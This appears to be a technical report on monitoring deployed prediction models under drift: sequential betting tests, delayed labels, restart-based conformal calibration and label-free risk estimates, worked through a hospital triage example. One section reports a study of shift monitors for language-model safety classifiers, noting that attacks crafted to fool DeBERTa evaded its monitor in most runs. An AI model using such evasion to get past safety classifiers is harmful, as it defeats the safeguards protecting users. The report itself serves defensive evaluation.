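The betting test was slower in all three tasks, but it never gave a false alarm at any threshold. The permitted false-alarm rate was 10%, so the test was quite conservative. It was faster than two other tests with false-alarm control. For the outliers, a test that adds the evidence instead of multiplying it took 444 rounds, and one based on an empirical Bernstein bound took 833.

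With ten labels per round instead of one, the betting test took 176 rounds on the outliers rather than 349. But it used about 1,760 labels instead of 349, so the extra labels per round help only if labels are easy to get.

### Which delays keep the guarantee

Timans and colleagues assume that each label arrives before the next round. They use "delay" to mean the time taken to detect a violation. Podkopaev and Ramdas say that their framework also works when labels arrive late in batches. They state no condition on the order of arrival or on how the delay relates to the loss, though such conditions matter once delays vary.

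With a fixed delay of 30 rounds, the hospital can process the labels in round order. Each bet still uses only losses from earlier rounds, so the wealth follows the same path as it would with immediate feedback, but 30 rounds later.

If patients are not independent, however, whether an alarm is false can depend on which information is used to define the risk. Suppose the stream consists of blocks of 31 patients. Each block has a 10% chance of an outbreak, in which the lists miss every patient, and there are no other misses. The hospital receives no labels from a block until it has issued the block's last list, so every patient's risk is 10% given what the hospital knows at the time. But with the fixed bet of 1.11, five misses in a row multiply the wealth by 32, so an outbreak in the first block is enough to trigger the alarm. The chance of an alarm in that block alone is therefore 10%, twice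 the permitted 5%. This alarm is correct under the hypothesis of Timans and colleagues, because earlier misses in the block make the next one certain, but it is false if the limit refers to the risk given what the hospital knew when it issued the list.

Splitting the rounds into 31 interleaved wealth processes solves this problem, because each process gets the label for its previous list before its next list arrives. To keep the total false-alarm probability at 5%, a process raises an alarm only when its wealth reaches 31 × 20 = 620. At a miss rate of 20%, this takes about 145 labels per process, or 4,500 rounds.

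If delays vary, processing labels in round order preserves the guarantee, but one slow label delays all the later ones. If one label in a hundred takes 300 rounds, the test usually runs more than 200 rounds behind. A label that never arrives stops the test permanently. To avoid this, the hospital can set a deadline and count any label still missing by then as a hit. This can only lower the recorded losses, so it doesn't add false alarms. But the test then excludes every miss that the hospital confirms after the deadline, so it may never raise an alarm.

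Processing labels in the order they arrive avoids the wait but can break the guarantee. Suppose missed patients return to the hospital the same day, while hits take 30 rounds to confirm. In the first 30 rounds, every label that arrives is a miss. With the fixed bet of 1.11, five misses are enough for an alarm, and even at a true miss rate of 10%, the chance of at least five in those rounds is 18%. The guarantee still holds in arrival order if patients are independent and the delay doesn't depend on whether the list missed.

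### Certifying safety from a recent window

The tests above treat the system as safe until the labels show otherwise. Lamaakal and colleagues' controller, *Drift2Act*, instead allows normal operation only while an upper bound on recent risk is below a limit τ.

In each round, the controller draws n past rounds at random from a recent window and obtains their labels. The bound, or *certificate*, is

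average loss in the sample + √(log(π²n²/(6δ(t))) / (2n)), with δ(t) = 6δ/(π²t²).

The shrinking values of δ(t) add up to δ, so all the certificates hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of labels can depend on earlier results, but every round in the window must have the same chance of being selected.

If the certificate is at or below τ, the controller can leave the model alone, recalibrate it, adapt it to recent inputs or request more labels. It chooses among these by estimating the type of drift from changes in the model's internal representations, confidence and calibration. If the certificate is above τ, the controller hands cases to a fallback such as human review. It then schedules a return to an earlier model or a retraining, with minimum waiting times between these steps.

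Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller with τ = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and a label delay of 50 rounds. The streams were tissue images from several hospitals, pictures in several artistic styles, and photographs with artificial drift.

| Stream | Violations: alarm only | Violations: no certificate | Violations: full controller | Full controller: recovery time in rounds | Full controller: total cost |
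|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | 46 | 7 | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |
| Artistic styles | 63 | 11 | 1 | 88 | 29.8 |
| Artificial drift | 52 | 8 | 0 | 58 | 21.2 |

On the tissue images, adapting the model continuously cost 58 units and still led to three violations. The full controller detected drift there after 20 rounds, well before any label from the new conditions could arrive, so its first warning must have come from signals that don't need labels.

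These results are hard to interpret because the violation counts and recovery times don't fit the paper's definitions. A violation is a round in which the risk exceeds τ, and the recovery time is the number of rounds from the start of the drift until the risk is at or below τ. A recovery time of 62 rounds therefore implies at least 62 violations, not the zero reported. The counts may refer to longer intervals, but as they stand they are weak evidence that the certificate prevented unsafe rounds.

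The number of labels the formula needs is another problem. In round 1,000, with an observed loss of 10%, it needs about 1,630 sampled labels to lower the certificate to 0.2. Even with no errors in the sample, it needs about 370. The paper reports a total cost of 24.6 units on the tissue images, which would cover at most 492 labels for the whole stream at 0.05 units each. The experiments may have used a tighter bound, or the reported cost may leave out the labels for the certificate.

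The certificate is valid even if the data drift within the window, because it bounds the average loss over those particular rounds, and random sampling estimates that average correctly with or without drift. But it doesn't bound the risk for the next patient. The theorem's window ends at the current round, while the algorithm's window ends d rounds earlier, at the latest round with available labels.

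Suppose the hospital uses a window of 200 rounds and a limit of 20%. After the clinic closes, the average miss rate in the window passes 20% once a third of the patients in the window come from the new conditions. This takes 67 rounds, and the labels take another 30, so for about 97 rounds even a perfect certificate would allow the hospital to keep issuing lists that miss 40% of diagnoses. Retraining can also make the certificate misleading, because a new model that has learned from cases in the window will probably have a lower average loss on them than on new patients.

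The hospital again has to assume a limit on how fast the risk changes if it wants to apply the certificate to the next patient, and a sudden change would violate that assumption. If the miss rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points per round, adding 1.3 points to the certificate accounts for the data in the window being about 130 rounds old on average.

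## Detecting a change and restarting calibration

After an alarm, the hospital needs a new threshold because the old one no longer works. If the old patients no longer resemble the new ones, it can discard the old labels and calibrate from scratch, a step called a *restart*. Liang and colleagues build a complete method around restarts, *DriftOCP* (online conformal prediction with drift detection). They also prove how well any method of this type can do.

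### How DriftOCP works

DriftOCP divides the stream into *stages*, and each restart begins a new stage. Within a stage, it works in blocks of 3, 9, 27, 81 rounds and so on, and keeps the threshold fixed within each block. (Liang and colleagues call these blocks "rounds", but in this report a round is a single patient.)

1. The system issues lists with the current threshold and records each miss.
2. After every label, it looks at all windows that end with the current round and start somewhere in the current block. For a window of m rounds, it calculates |misses − αm|/√m.
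3. If this value exceeds a detection limit σ for any window, the system restarts. The next block has three rounds again and keeps the old threshold.
4. If the block ends without an alarm, the system chooses a new threshold so that the share of the block's scores above it is as close as possible to α.

Step 2 divides by √m because chance fluctuations in the number of misses grow in proportion to √m. It checks many starting points because deviations can cancel. If the miss rate is too low for 200 rounds and then too high for 200, the total over all 400 looks normal, but the last 200 stand out.

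The calibration set is always the last complete block of the current stage. Without a restart, the triage stream has eight blocks. The last one begins in round 3,280 and uses a threshold based on 2,187 scores.

A restart discards every score from the old stage, including those that triggered the alarm, so the first thresholds after it come from very small samples. With three scores, the lowest threshold that satisfies step 4 is the highest of the three, and a new patient's score has a 25% chance of exceeding it if conditions are stable. With nine scores, the threshold is the second highest and the miss rate is 20%. With 27 scores, the miss rate is 14%. Over the first 363 rounds after a restart, this adds up to about ten extra misses, even if the restart was unnecessary.

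The proofs use a detection limit of σ = 24√log(4τ), where τ is the round in which the block starts. With this limit, DriftOCP could never restart in the triage stream. Even if every list in the last block missed, the value in step 2 would reach only 55, below that block's limit of 74. The earlier blocks are shorter, and the value can't reach the limit in any of them either.

Liang and colleagues use σ = 4 in their experiments. When the children's clinic closes and the miss rate jumps from 10% to 40%, the value grows like 0.3√m and passes 4 after about 178 rounds. A rise to 20% takes 1,600 rounds to detect, and so does a drop to 0%, where the lists have become so long that they never miss.

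### What the regret bounds mean

Regret here doesn't refer to the pinball loss. It is the sum of conditional coverage gaps that exposed the pattern of nine full lists and an empty one:

regret = Σ E|P(hit in round t, given the past data and random choices) − (1 − α)|.

The regret divided by T is the average deviation, and the expected long-run coverage differs from its target by at most this amount.

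The guarantee requires independent data, but their distribution may change. The model that produces the scores must be trained on separate data, the scores must have a continuous distribution, and each label must arrive before the next round. If patients infect one another and misses come in clusters, the clusters can trigger restarts even if the overall miss rate hasn't changed.

For gradual drift, the bound uses the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* (KS distance) between two distributions of scores, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions. KS_T is the sum of these distances over all pairs of consecutive rounds. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

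- √((N + 1)T) if the distribution changes abruptly N times;
- √T + KS_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3) if it drifts gradually.

Liang and colleagues prove lower bounds of the same order for every method that chooses its thresholds from past scores, so no such method can do substantially better in the worst case.

With six changes in 7,000 rounds, the first expression, √(7 × 7,000), is about 221. Dividing by 7,000 gives an average deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points if nothing changes. These figures show how the bound scales, but the constants in the proof are too large for them to be guarantees for the hospital.

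#### Where the square root comes from

The miss rate of a threshold based on n scores is typically off by order 1/√n. The next block has 3n rounds, so it contributes about 3n/√n = 3√n to the regret. Because the blocks grow, the last one dominates the sum, so a stable segment of length m contributes about √m. The proof also has to cover changes that the test hasn't yet detected.

1. With very high probability, the observed number of misses in every window is close to its expected value.
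2. While the distribution and the threshold both stay fixed, the deviation is the same in every round. If its sum over m rounds were much larger than √m, the test would have raised an alarm. An undetected change can therefore add only about √m as well.
3. False alarms are so rare under the proof's detection limit that each stable segment overlaps at most two stages.
4. The regret is therefore at most proportional to the sum of the square roots of the segment lengths. For N + 1 segments with a total length of T, this sum is largest when all have the same length, and it then equals √((N + 1)T).

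In slides about the paper, Liang and colleagues attribute the regret to the unavoidable delay in detecting drift. With m labels, no test the hospital uses can distinguish a change in the miss rate of less than about 1/√m from noise.

#### Where the two-thirds power comes from

Gradual drift involves the same tradeoff as choosing a window length. If the distribution moves by v = KS_T/T per round, a threshold based on m recent scores has a sampling error of about 1/√m and a drift error of about vm. The two errors are equal when m = v^(−2/3), where each is about v^(1/3). Over T rounds, the error adds up to about T × (KS_T/T)^(1/3) = KS_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

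The earlier window example used a rate of v = 0.0001. At that rate, KS_T is 0.7 and the drift term is 325, or 4.6 percentage points per round. The best window in that example had a total error of 3.4 points, so the two calculations roughly agree.

A worst-case stream can reach this level through small jumps in its distribution. Suppose the distribution shifts by 4.6 points every 464 rounds. Each jump is about as large as the sampling error of 464 scores, so by the time there are enough labels to detect it reliably, the distribution is about to shift again.

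#### When the model keeps learning

A second version, DriftOCP-full, covers models that train on the stream. It trains the model on all earlier data but calibrates only on the previous block, because old cases can still improve the model after they stop being representative. The proof requires a stable learning algorithm, meaning that replacing one of m training examples changes no prediction by more than a constant divided by m. The bounds have the same form if this constant is moderate and the outcomes don't cluster too tightly. However, the drift term now depends on changes in the data, which can be much larger than changes in the scores.

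The matching lower bound applies only to prediction sets made of a limited number of intervals. Liang and colleagues explain this restriction with an example for outcomes between 0 and 1. If we divide that range into many thin slices and keep the first 90% of each, the resulting set covers close to 90% of any smooth distribution without using any data. It therefore has almost no regret, despite being useless.

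### Experiments against adaptive conformal inference

Liang and colleagues trained a random forest on 500 cases, kept it fixed and ran DriftOCP for 10,000 rounds with α = 0.1. They compared it with adaptive conformal inference at constant step sizes of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and with two schedules of decreasing step sizes. To estimate true coverage, they drew 500 fresh cases from the current distribution in every round. They averaged the results over 40 runs according to the text, but 20 according to the figure caption.

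| Stream | What changes | Difficulty for a single step size |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt changes | Noise rises from 0.5 to 2.0 at round 4,000 and to 3.5 at round 7,000 | Small steps lag behind |
| Steady bias | Average outcome rises by 0.002 per round, to 20 | Small steps never catch up |
| Growing noise | Standard deviation rises from 1 to 9 | The ideal threshold keeps rising |
| No drift | Nothing | Large steps make the threshold unstable |

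The paper shows regret only as curves. On each of the four streams, DriftOCP's regret was comparable to that of the best step size for that stream, which a user would know only in hindsight. No single step size did well on all four.

With the steady bias, the threshold has to rise by 0.002 per round on average to keep up. The update raises it by an average of η × (miss rate − 0.1) per round, so with η = 0.01 the miss rate has to be 30%. It falls to 12% with η = 0.1 and to 10.4% with η = 0.5. But when nothing drifts, a step size of 0.5 raises the threshold by 0.45 after every miss, about as much as the standard deviation of the noise.

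The comparison leaves out the strongest alternatives: a simple sliding window and methods that combine several step sizes, such as DtACI. It therefore doesn't show that restarts are better than those.

DriftOCP-full was tested on streams with change points at rounds 3,333 and 6,667. With a linear model that kept learning, it produced the narrowest intervals and held coverage near 90%. A fixed model trained on 100 early cases gave wider intervals, and its coverage fluctuated more after the changes.

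### Extension: restarts when labels are late

The calculations in this part extend DriftOCP to late labels. They do not come from Liang and colleagues, whose proofs and experiments use immediate labels.

Each change now adds up to d + 1 = 31 blind rounds before the test can start collecting evidence. Six changes make 186 blind rounds. If each change shifts the miss rate by 30 points, these rounds add 186 × 0.3 = 56 to the regret, and the average deviation in the earlier example rises from 3.2 to 4.0 points. In the worst case, when every list in the blind periods misses, the average deviation rises to 5.6 points.

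Calibration can also continue to use old data after a restart if the system sorts labels by arrival. Suppose the hospital knows the clinic's closing date and restarts calibration in round 1,001. The labels that arrive in rounds 1,001 to 1,030 belong to patients from rounds 971 to 1,000, before the closure. Sorted by arrival, these 30 labels fill the new blocks of 3 and 9 rounds and two-thirds of the block of 27. To prevent this, the system has to store the round number with every case and admit a label only if its round belongs to the new stage.

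The labels still in transit when a change is detected are valuable. Suppose the detection limit is σ = 2, so the test needs about 44 labels from the new conditions. The 44th arrives at the end of round 1,074, when the labels for rounds 1,045 to 1,074 are still in transit. With a fixed delay, all 30 of these come from after the closure.

The new stage has its first three labels by the end of round 1,077 if it includes these patients, but not until the end of round 1,107 if it starts with the next patient to arrive. Using the labels in transit therefore avoids 30 more rounds at the old threshold, which would produce about nine misses.

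The hospital could calibrate immediately on the 44 labels that triggered the alarm. But the test selected that window because it contained unusually many misses, so the new threshold would tend to be too high. That may be acceptable for a few dozen patients after a dangerous change.

A threshold that moves after every loss needs a different rule. Suppose the hospital moves the threshold directly from 0.80 to 0.95 and keeps η = 0.01. The 30 pending losses come from lists issued at 0.80, and 40% of them are misses. If the system uses these losses to update the new threshold, they raise it by 30 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.09, to about 1.04, and every patient gets the full list. The hospital should include these losses in its error count but not use them to update the threshold.

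Refilling a large calibration sample takes even longer. El Halabi and Brandt start updating only after the delay has passed and the calibration window is full. If the hospital emptied a window of 250 scores and followed the same rule, it would wait 280 rounds before updating again.

### Scheduled restarts, detected restarts or continuous adjustment

A false restart discards good data, and bad data stays in use after a missed change. The table shows both effects for the clinic closure in round 1,001, assuming immediate labels and the same scores as before. The scheduled rule leaves the threshold unchanged between restarts.

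| Rule | Extra misses before the restart | Extra misses after it |
|---|---|---|
| Restart on the announced date | 0 | 11 |
| DriftOCP with σ = 2 | 13 | 11 |
| DriftOCP with σ = 4 | 112 | 10 |
| Restart every 1,000 rounds | 150 on average | 11 |
| Continuous adjustment with η = 0.01 | 15 in total | No restart |

DriftOCP does badly at σ = 4 partly because the closure falls only 92 rounds before the end of a block, which is too few for an alarm. The next threshold is based on 637 patients from before the closure and 92 from after it, so it lowers the miss rate only from 40% to 29%. The smaller deviation is harder to detect, and the alarm takes another 443 rounds.

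At σ = 2, the alarm comes after 44 rounds. In calm periods the value in step 2 usually stays below 1, so false restarts should still be uncommon. They are more likely right after a restart, when the thresholds are based on only nine scores.

Continuous adjustment does well here because its step happens to suit the change. It doesn't require detecting a change, and it handles small changes that a test would miss for thousands of rounds. But its threshold keeps fluctuating when the data are stable. If it adjusts a working level, it may also rely on outdated scores, because such methods usually leave the old residuals unchanged, as Jun and Ohn note. Experts with limited lifetimes are a compromise, because new ones start every round without waiting for an alarm.

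If the hospital knows the date of a change, it should use it. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (2026) describes two ways to do so. The *restarted quantile* discards the earlier scores at each announced break and computes the threshold from the scores that follow. *Restarted adaptive conformal inference* resets the threshold to a fresh quantile and then adjusts it in larger steps for a while.

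After a restart, the quantile interpolates between neighbouring scores at rank 1 + (n − 1)(1 − α), without the usual small-sample correction. If the scores are spread evenly, its miss rate is 30% with three scores and 18% with nine.

A more cautious hospital could apply the split conformal recipe, which requires the full list until there are nine scores. With a delay of 30 rounds, the ninth label arrives at the end of round 1,039, so 39 patients would get the full list. That is a lot of full lists for a routine update, but they eliminate the misses of the blind period, which a restart triggered by detection cannot do.

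### What a restart does to the error budget

A restart replaces the calibration data, but earlier misses still count towards the long-run average. In the example with σ = 4, the hospital has about 265 misses, 112 more than planned, when it restarts in round 1,535. If the new lists then miss exactly 10% of diagnoses, it ends the stream with about 812 misses instead of 700.

To finish with 700, the hospital would have to lower its target to 8% for the remaining 5,465 rounds. Later patients would then get longer lists to make up for errors that affected earlier patients. If the target is meant to protect each patient, the hospital should leave it at 10% and report the excess. Under a hard quota, the hospital couldn't do this, because a restart can't reset the running count.

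Restarts also weaken the long-run guarantee of a continuously adjusted threshold. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) proves a bound for delayed updates that move both ends of a forecast interval. It has the same form as Wang and Simeone's bound, which is 0.019 for the triage stream.

The proof needs an unbroken chain of updates. If restarts also move the threshold, then once all pending losses are counted,

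excess misses = (net change in the threshold − sum of the jumps at restarts)/η.

When the clinic closes, a jump in the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 avoids the 15 extra misses that the update would need to raise it that far. But a false restart that lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 causes 15 extra misses if the update has to raise it again. Without a limit on the number of restarts, this can happen repeatedly.

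Six restarts split the stream into seven chains, each of which can have up to 131 excess misses. The combined bound is 0.13, which is larger than the target. A sequential test has a similar problem. Each time an e-process restarts at a wealth of 1, there is a new chance of a false alarm, so the hospital has to divide its 5% allowance among all the restarts.

### Alarms and adaptation in safety classifiers

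A system can raise an alarm before any labels arrive if the change is visible in the model's scores. It could then adapt the old calibration data to the new conditions instead of discarding them. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested both steps on classifiers that estimate whether a prompt to a language model is harmful.

The detection experiment combined four classifiers, five types of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 configurations. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The monitor calculated the KS distance between the latest 100 or 200 scores and a fixed sample from the start of the stream. Leong ran 50 streams without a shift and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile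 of their highest distances.

The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 configurations (86.8%; an earlier version of the paper gave 86.6%). Success meant that the alarm came after the shift began and that a matching stream without a shift triggered no alarm. All 800 shifted streams eventually triggered an alarm, so the 106 failures were all false alarms. With a window of 100, successful alarms came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift. The averages for each combination of classifier and shift ranged from 24 to 94.

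These figures don't show that the monitor detects a loss of accuracy. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and all the reference prompts were harmless, so a classifier that recognised every harmful prompt would also trigger the alarm. Failing to raise an alarm when accuracy falls is more dangerous. When Leong streamed 22 attacks designed to fool one of the classifiers, DeBERTa, its monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the attacks received scores typical of safe prompts.

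Ordinary variety in the prompts can also cause false alarms. When harmless prompts came from five sources instead of one, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold using the mixed prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%. Without that correction, restarting calibration after every alarm would often discard good data.

In the adaptation step, Leong set a target coverage of 90% and gave more weight to calibration cases that resembled the new prompts. Leong estimated the weights with a logistic regression trained to distinguish old prompts from new ones using each classifier's internal representation of the text. The table gives the coverage after the shift.

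| Classifier | Real jailbreak prompts: unweighted | Real jailbreak prompts: weighted | Paraphrases: unweighted | Paraphrases: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% | 98.5% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79% | 81% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 56% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 69% | 76.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

The weighting helped DeBERTa, but it had almost no effect on the other three in most tests. Their representations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and there were only 300 calibration cases, so the regression could separate old from new prompts perfectly. Every old case scored as equally unlike the new ones, so all of them got the same minimum weight.

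This failure is easy to overlook. The *effective sample size*, a standard check on weights, was at its maximum of 300. That normally indicates that the weight isn't concentrated on a few cases, but here it meant that the weights contained no information.

Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage on the jailbreak prompts to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights for both models collapsed again. Leong didn't repeat the coverage test for the other shifts or measure how large the prediction sets became.

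The coverage test also involved a change in the labels that weights based on the inputs aren't designed to correct, since all the calibration cases were harmless and all the shifted ones were harmful. Leong evaluated the alarm and the adaptation separately, so the study doesn't show how well they would work together in a deployed system.

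## Estimating the risk before labels arrive

Restarts and sequential tests both need labels from the new conditions, and none arrive during the blind period. The hospital can estimate the miss rate from each patient's symptoms and the model's output, which it sees immediately, but only if it makes an assumption about how diagnoses relate to symptoms.

### What inputs and outputs can reveal

Counting the children among new patients can reveal the clinic's closure long before the first new label arrives. The model's probabilities can also be used to estimate the miss rate without labels. If a shortlist contains influenza at 0.55 and pneumonia at 0.25, the model assigns a 20% probability to diagnoses not on the list. The average of this probability over patients is the estimated miss rate.

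The estimate is right if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that diagnoses it gives a 20% chance are correct 20% of the time. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that concept drift destroys calibration, so the method typically overestimates performance during drift, when an accurate figure matters most.

Some changes are invisible to every method of this kind. Consider a viral infection that can look like appendicitis:

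- Before the change, half of all patients have stomach pain, and 20% of those have the infection.
- After the change, half of all patients have stomach pain, and 80% of those have the infection.

The other patients with stomach pain have appendicitis. The shortlist for stomach pain contains appendicitis but not the infection, so only patients with the infection get a wrong list. The miss rate therefore rises from 10% to 40%, but the distribution of symptoms stays the same. The distribution of anything the hospital computes from the symptoms also stays the same, including the model's probabilities, the list lengths and any predicted errors. An alarm based on these quantities is as likely to go off after the change as before it, so if its false alarm rate is at most 5%, it detects the change at most 5% of the time.

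### Correcting for a new mix of diagnoses

Label shift is easier to handle, on the assumption that the symptoms of each illness keep their distribution.

Let π(j) be the current share of patients with diagnosis j. Let C(i, j) be the probability that the model ranks diagnosis i highest when the true diagnosis is j. These probabilities form the *confusion matrix*. They stay the same under label shift as long as the model does, so the hospital can estimate them from old labelled patients. The share of patients for whom the model ranks i highest is then

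m(i) = Σ C(i, j)·π(j), or m = Cπ in matrix form.

The hospital can count m without labels. If C is invertible, the current shares are

π = C⁻¹m.

At a fixed threshold, the miss rate R(j) for each diagnosis also stays the same, so the overall miss rate is Σ π(j)·R(j).

In the earlier influenza example, the lists miss 4% of influenza cases and 16% of other cases. Suppose the model ranks influenza highest for 90% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, and for 27% of all patients at the end of the season. The correction then goes as follows.

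1. If π is the share of influenza, 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.27.
2. Solving for π gives (0.27 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.1, so one patient in ten has influenza.
3. The estimated miss rate is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 16% = 14.8%.

This estimate can be very precise if the hospital already knows C and R well. With 31 patients, sampling error in the share of influenza predictions then adds about 1.4 percentage points of error to the estimated miss rate, compared with a standard error of 6.4 points for an estimate from 31 true labels.

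The precision is misleading if the assumption fails. Suppose influenza still makes up half of all cases, but a new strain looks different and the model recognises only 50% of them. It then ranks influenza highest for 35% of patients, and the corrected estimates are 21% for the share of influenza and 13.4% for the miss rate. If the lists miss 30% of cases of the new strain, the true miss rate is 23%. The closure of the children's clinic also violates the assumption, because children then make up more of the patients with each illness.

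The correction also becomes unstable when the model barely distinguishes between two diagnoses. The divisor, which was 0.7 in the example, is then close to zero, so small sampling errors cause large errors in the estimated shares, which can even be negative.

*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the correction to update a model continuously. The model starts with labelled data and then receives only a few unlabelled cases per round. In each round, the algorithm estimates the class shares, weights each class's loss on the original labelled data by its estimated share, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The estimated loss is unbiased if C is invertible and the original labelled sample is large. Individual loss estimates may not be convex, because some estimated shares can be negative, but the proof only requires their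 expected value to be convex, which it is.

Their full algorithm runs several learners with different step sizes. Its guarantee concerns *dynamic regret*, the total expected loss in excess of the best model for each round. Apart from constants, the expected dynamic regret is at most

V_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

where V_T adds up the changes in all class shares from round to round. The algorithm doesn't need to know V_T, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case. If influenza's share moves between 50% and 10% ten times in 7,000 rounds, V_T is 8 and the expression comes to about 0.10 per round. A second version reuses past information and does better when the shifts follow a pattern, such as the seasons.

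The rate has the same form as DriftOCP's for gradual drift, even though Bai and colleagues use no labels after deployment. But their result compares one model with another and doesn't control the miss rate. If even the best model makes many errors, an algorithm with low regret will too.

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) studies the related problem of detecting a change in class shares without labels and as soon as possible.

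When labels do arrive, they can show whether a correction helped. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) checks this with a betting test. Suppose the hospital announces that influenza's share will fall from 50% to 10%. The correction multiplies the model's probability of influenza by 0.2 and the probability of anything else by 1.8, then rescales them to sum to 1. After each label, the test multiplies its wealth by the corrected probability of the true diagnosis divided by the original one. If the original model gave a patient a 50% chance of influenza, a diagnosis of influenza multiplies the wealth by 0.2 and any other diagnosis multiplies it by 1.8. If the correction is right, the wealth would pass 20 after about eight labels from such patients.

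The hospital must fix the correction before it sees these labels. Passing 20 means the corrected model predicts better than the original, but a somewhat different correction might have passed too. The 5% limit on false confirmations also assumes that the original probabilities are accurate when nothing has shifted.

### Predicting which outputs are wrong

A second model can learn to predict the errors of the first. This may be easier than diagnosing the patient, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of patients for whom the first does badly. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) combines such an error estimator with Podkopaev and Ramdas's running-risk test.

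Amoukou and colleagues use predicted errors only to separate high errors from low ones, because averaging the predictions would require them to be accurate. On labelled data, they search for the cut-off that flags as many high-error cases as possible while keeping the share of wrong flags below 20%. After deployment, they track the share of cases flagged.

Suppose the lists miss the correct diagnosis for 10% of patients in the calibration data. The estimator flags 8% of patients, made up of 6.5% whose lists miss the diagnosis and 1.5% whose lists include it. After the clinic closes, the estimator flags 30% of patients. If at most 1.5% of patients are still flagged when their lists include the diagnosis, the lists must miss it for at least 28.5%.

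The proof turns this subtraction into a test by adding margins for sampling error, including a confidence sequence for the share of flagged patients. Its central assumption is that the share of flagged hits, averaged over the rounds so far, never exceeds its level in the calibration data. If this holds, the false-alarm probability stays within the chosen limit. An influx of patients who look difficult but get correct lists would violate the assumption. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that it always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

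The experiments use a more sensitive version of the test that compares flagged misses after deployment (here 28.5%) with flagged misses in the calibration data (6.5%). Its guarantee covers only flagged misses. If these rise while unflagged misses fall by the same amount, the test can raise an alarm even though the overall miss rate hasn't changed.

Amoukou and colleagues created 7,273 shifts in four datasets covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit applications and health. The error estimators explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors, but the flag-based test still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A test based on average predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% false alarms.

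The comparison is less direct because the two tests were scored against different sets of harmful shifts. A shift counted as harmful for a test if the same type of test would have raised an alarm using the true errors. This made 2,971 shifts harmful for the flag-based test and 1,218 for the other. When harmful shifts are rarer, false alarms tend to make up a larger share of all alarms.

The second large experiment used US census data and defined harm only as a higher error than in calibration. Each model was trained to predict incomes in one state and then tested on data from other states and years, with the shift starting in round 3,300.

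| Test | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false | Mean time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 48% | 1.9% | Round 3,727 |
| Average predicted error | 1% | 19% | Round 4,945 |

If these times count from the start of the stream, the flag-based test took 427 rounds after the shift to detect it. The test also missed half of the harmful shifts. In the triage example, a betting test whose labels arrive 30 rounds late detects a miss rate of 20% after about 97 rounds. The data differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that late labels could reveal a large change before an error estimator does. The estimator is more useful when labels take months to arrive.

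### Correcting predicted losses with a few true labels

A small number of labels can replace the assumption about flagged hits. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* estimates the risk in each round as

average predicted loss of unlabelled cases + (average true loss − average predicted loss) of labelled cases.

The method calculates predicted losses using substitute labels from a second model. Suppose the predicted miss rate is 25% among 900 unlabelled patients and 24% among 100 labelled ones, whose true miss rate is 38%. The substitute labels understate the miss rate among the labelled patients by 14 percentage points, so the method adds 14 points to the 25% and estimates a miss rate of 39%.

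The errors of the substitute labels cancel on average, however bad those labels are, so the method's false-alarm guarantee does not depend on their quality or the type of drift. Their quality affects only the precision. At a true miss rate of 20%, 100 labels alone give a standard error of 4.0 points. If the predicted losses are wrong for 4% of patients, equally often in each direction, the standard error falls to 2.4 points, which would otherwise take about 277 labels. If the predicted losses are unrelated to the true losses, it rises to 5.8 points. To limit this increase, the method can multiply both predicted averages by a factor tuned on past data.

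The method needs at least one true label from the current conditions in every round, which late labels can't provide. If the hospital in the stomach-pain example corrected today's predictions with labels from 31 rounds ago, it would estimate a miss rate of 10% when the true rate is 40%, because the predicted rate stays at 10% and the old labels show no bias. To use the method during the blind period, the hospital would have to pay to have some randomly chosen diagnoses confirmed quickly.

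### When a language model supplies the labels

A language model that grades each output can supply a substitute label within seconds, and companies already monitor their chatbots this way. But the grading model's provider may update it without notice, so a fall in the scores can mean that the product got worse or that the grading became stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell the two apart.

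Li's monitor scores every item with a cheap judge and a random share with a more expensive one, then combines the scores in a prediction-powered betting test. To check the expensive judge, Li adds *anchors*, a fixed set of old items with human scores. In the main configuration, the current judge rescores one of 200 anchors after every five new items. A second betting test compares the gap between judge and human scores with its value at the start. Because the anchors are fixed, this test can detect changes in the judge without being affected by changes in the product.

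The monitor attributes a change in scores to the judge if the anchor test raises an alarm before the product test does or within a set number of items afterward, called the *guard window*. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product. The window matters because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores and can trigger the product test first. With only 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, the monitor attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other, although only the judge had changed.

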